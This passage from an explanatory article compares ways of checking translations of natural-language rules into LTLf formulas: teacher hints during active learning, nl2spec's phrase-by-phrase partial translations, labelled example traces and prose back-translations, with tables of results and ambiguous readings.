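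- Does anything happen that should not?
- Is something required missing?
- Do events happen in the wrong order?
- Is a task left unfinished?
- Does something happen too often or not often enough?

If the teacher answers yes, the learner can ask which events are involved and what should happen instead. In the delivery robot example, the teacher says that a delivery should follow a pickup. The learner turns this into G(pickup → F deliver), which the intended rule implies but which is weaker than that rule. The run needed 16 labels with this hint and 20 without it.

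The learner can use the answers in two ways. With ranking, it puts formulas of the suggested kind first but keeps all the others. With pruning, it searches only formulas of that kind, and widens the search only if none of them fits the labels. The table shows the results when the learner compared its leading formula with every rival. A general hint identifies the kind of problem, while a specific one states a requirement.

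| Hint | Free traces: correct results | Free traces: average labels | Environments: correct results | Environments: average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| Correct general hint, ranking | 100 of 100 | 16.0 | 80 of 80 | 12.4 |
| Correct general hint, pruning | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| Wrong general hint, ranking | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
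| Wrong general hint, pruning | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |
| Wrong specific hint, pruning | 58 of 100 | 15.1 | not reported | not reported |

Correct hints saved at most 16% of the labels, or about two per session, and the teacher had to answer extra questions in return. Wrong hints used for pruning reduced the success rate to between 54% and 74%. They also shortened many sessions, because the learner ran out of rival formulas sooner. A user who reached an answer quickly would therefore have no reason to suspect a problem.

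Not all of these failures would matter in practice. In one example, the wrong hint F a led the learner to F G a instead of the target G F a, which is almost equivalent over finite traces. Still, wrong hints did no harm when the learner used them only for ranking, which is a good reason to use prose to decide which traces to show first and to use only the labels to eliminate candidates.

The experiment also left out the difficult step of translating hints into LTLf. A program supplied the hints, and Roy and Huang assumed that something else, such as a language model, had already translated the specific ones correctly. A real hint can be as ambiguous as the original rule. If a reviewer says "the user has to approve first", the translator must again decide whether one approval covers every later message.

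### Checking a translation phrase by phrase

Another way to use prose is to match each part of the formula with the words it came from. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model for a formula and a list of these partial translations. The user can add, edit or delete them, and the model then generates a new formula. The tool queries the model several times, shows how often its answers agree, and offers the less common translations in a menu.

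To test the tool, the researchers asked five experts for sentences that a neural translator would find difficult. The experts supplied 36, each with a formula. Codex, a 2022 language model, translated 16 correctly on its first attempt and 31 after edits to the partial translations. The 15 additional sentences took an average of 1.86 rounds each.

The researchers made the edits themselves and had the experts' formulas to compare with, so these figures show that small corrections can guide a model to a known target, but not how often a reviewer would notice that a correction was needed. The user also has to read fragments of logic, which PICK's participants didn't have to do. Current models would probably make fewer initial mistakes than Codex did, so the gain from editing might be smaller today.

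At least nine of the 36 sentences were ambiguous, and one of them shows how phrases and traces could work together. It reads "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b must hold now or in the next state. The tool's first formula required b to hold two states later. There are at least two more readings, and two traces are enough to separate all four:

| Meaning of "in the next two steps" | Formula | {a} {b} {} | {a} {} {b} |
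|---|---|---|---|
| Now or in the next state | G(a → (b ∨ X b)) | accept | reject |
| Two states later | G(a → X X b) | reject | accept |
| In both of the next two states | G(a → (X b ∧ X X b)) | reject | reject |
| In at least one of the next two states | G(a → (X b ∨ X X b)) | accept | accept |

The partial translation shows which phrase is ambiguous, and the traces let someone who can't read the formulas choose a meaning. A paraphrase that repeated "in the next two steps" would not help them choose.

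Phrase-by-phrase checking is weaker when every part looks right but the parts are combined wrongly. Cosler and colleagues' main example begins with "Globally" and forbids two grants from holding together "until it is allowed". The tool returns G(¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a), where g0 and g1 are the grants and a means that they may hold together. It correctly links "do not hold at the same time" to ¬(g0 ∧ g1).

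Cosler and colleagues describe the whole formula as correct, but it has two consequences that a reader might not expect. It rejects a run in which nothing ever happens, because `U` requires permission to come eventually. It also renews the ban as soon as `a` stops being true, so permission never covers later states. The word "Globally" may justify the second consequence, but a reviewer should get to decide. T1 and T2 raise the same two questions about the message rule, and checking the individual phrases reveals neither.

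### Prose, traces, or both

A back-translation may be enough when the rule is simple and a mistake would do little harm. It is quick to read, needs no list of rival formulas, and can reveal that the translator has left out half the requirement. Participants in Ye and Yin's study rejected many poor translations this way. A back-translation is less dependable when a small difference in timing matters and the reader has no reason to look for it.

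Traces work better than prose when several formulas are plausible and the difference between them is hard to put into words. But a tool that shows only traces doesn't help the reviewer find errors that all the candidates share or propositions that are poorly defined.

Reviewers probably need both traces and a prose paraphrase for an important rule, but showing them more information may not help. Accuracy did not change significantly when PICK displayed the candidate expressions beside the examples, though those studies did not test English descriptions. A paraphrase could even make the labels worse if reviewers start judging whether each trace fits the paraphrase instead of whether the rule should allow it.

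It would therefore make sense to define the propositions in prose first, then ask for labels, and only then show the back-translation. By that point the reviewer has thought about idle sessions and second messages, and is more likely to notice if the back-translation doesn't mention them. The study by Fakhoury and colleagues offers some support for this order, because programmers judged code more accurately after answering questions about tests. If the reviewer objects to something in the back-translation, the translator can add a candidate and rerun the search for new disagreements.

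Prose can also describe a trace instead of a formula. "The user approves once. The agent then sends two messages" is easier to read than a row of symbols, and it avoids the word "until". A program can produce such sentences from fixed templates, because each state lists only what is true at that moment.

Prasad and colleagues argue that better language models will change what reviewers spend their time on rather than make their work unnecessary. If a translator makes fewer obvious mistakes, reviewers can give more attention to unusual cases and to differences between plausible readings. Even a perfect translator could not determine which of readings A, B and C the person who wrote the message rule wanted.

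If a model detects an ambiguity, a prose question such as "Does one approval cover all later messages?" would often be the quickest way to resolve it. Searching for disagreements between candidate formulas is still useful because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the ambiguity. The search can find a difference that both the model and the reviewer missed, or prove that none is left.

Prasad and colleagues also argue that labels provide a second, independent statement of what the user wants. When software generates a formula directly from a sentence, a mistake in the sentence goes straight into the formula, with nothing else to check it against. A back-translation comes from that formula, so it can repeat the mistake, whereas a reviewer's label on a concrete session can contradict both the formula and its back-translation.

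Reviewers could keep that judgment together with a sentence explaining it, such as "rejected because each message needs its own approval". A program can then automatically test any later version of the formula against the judgment. If the system gains new propositions, for example when it starts to record which message each approval refers to, developers can use the explanation to work out what to preserve.
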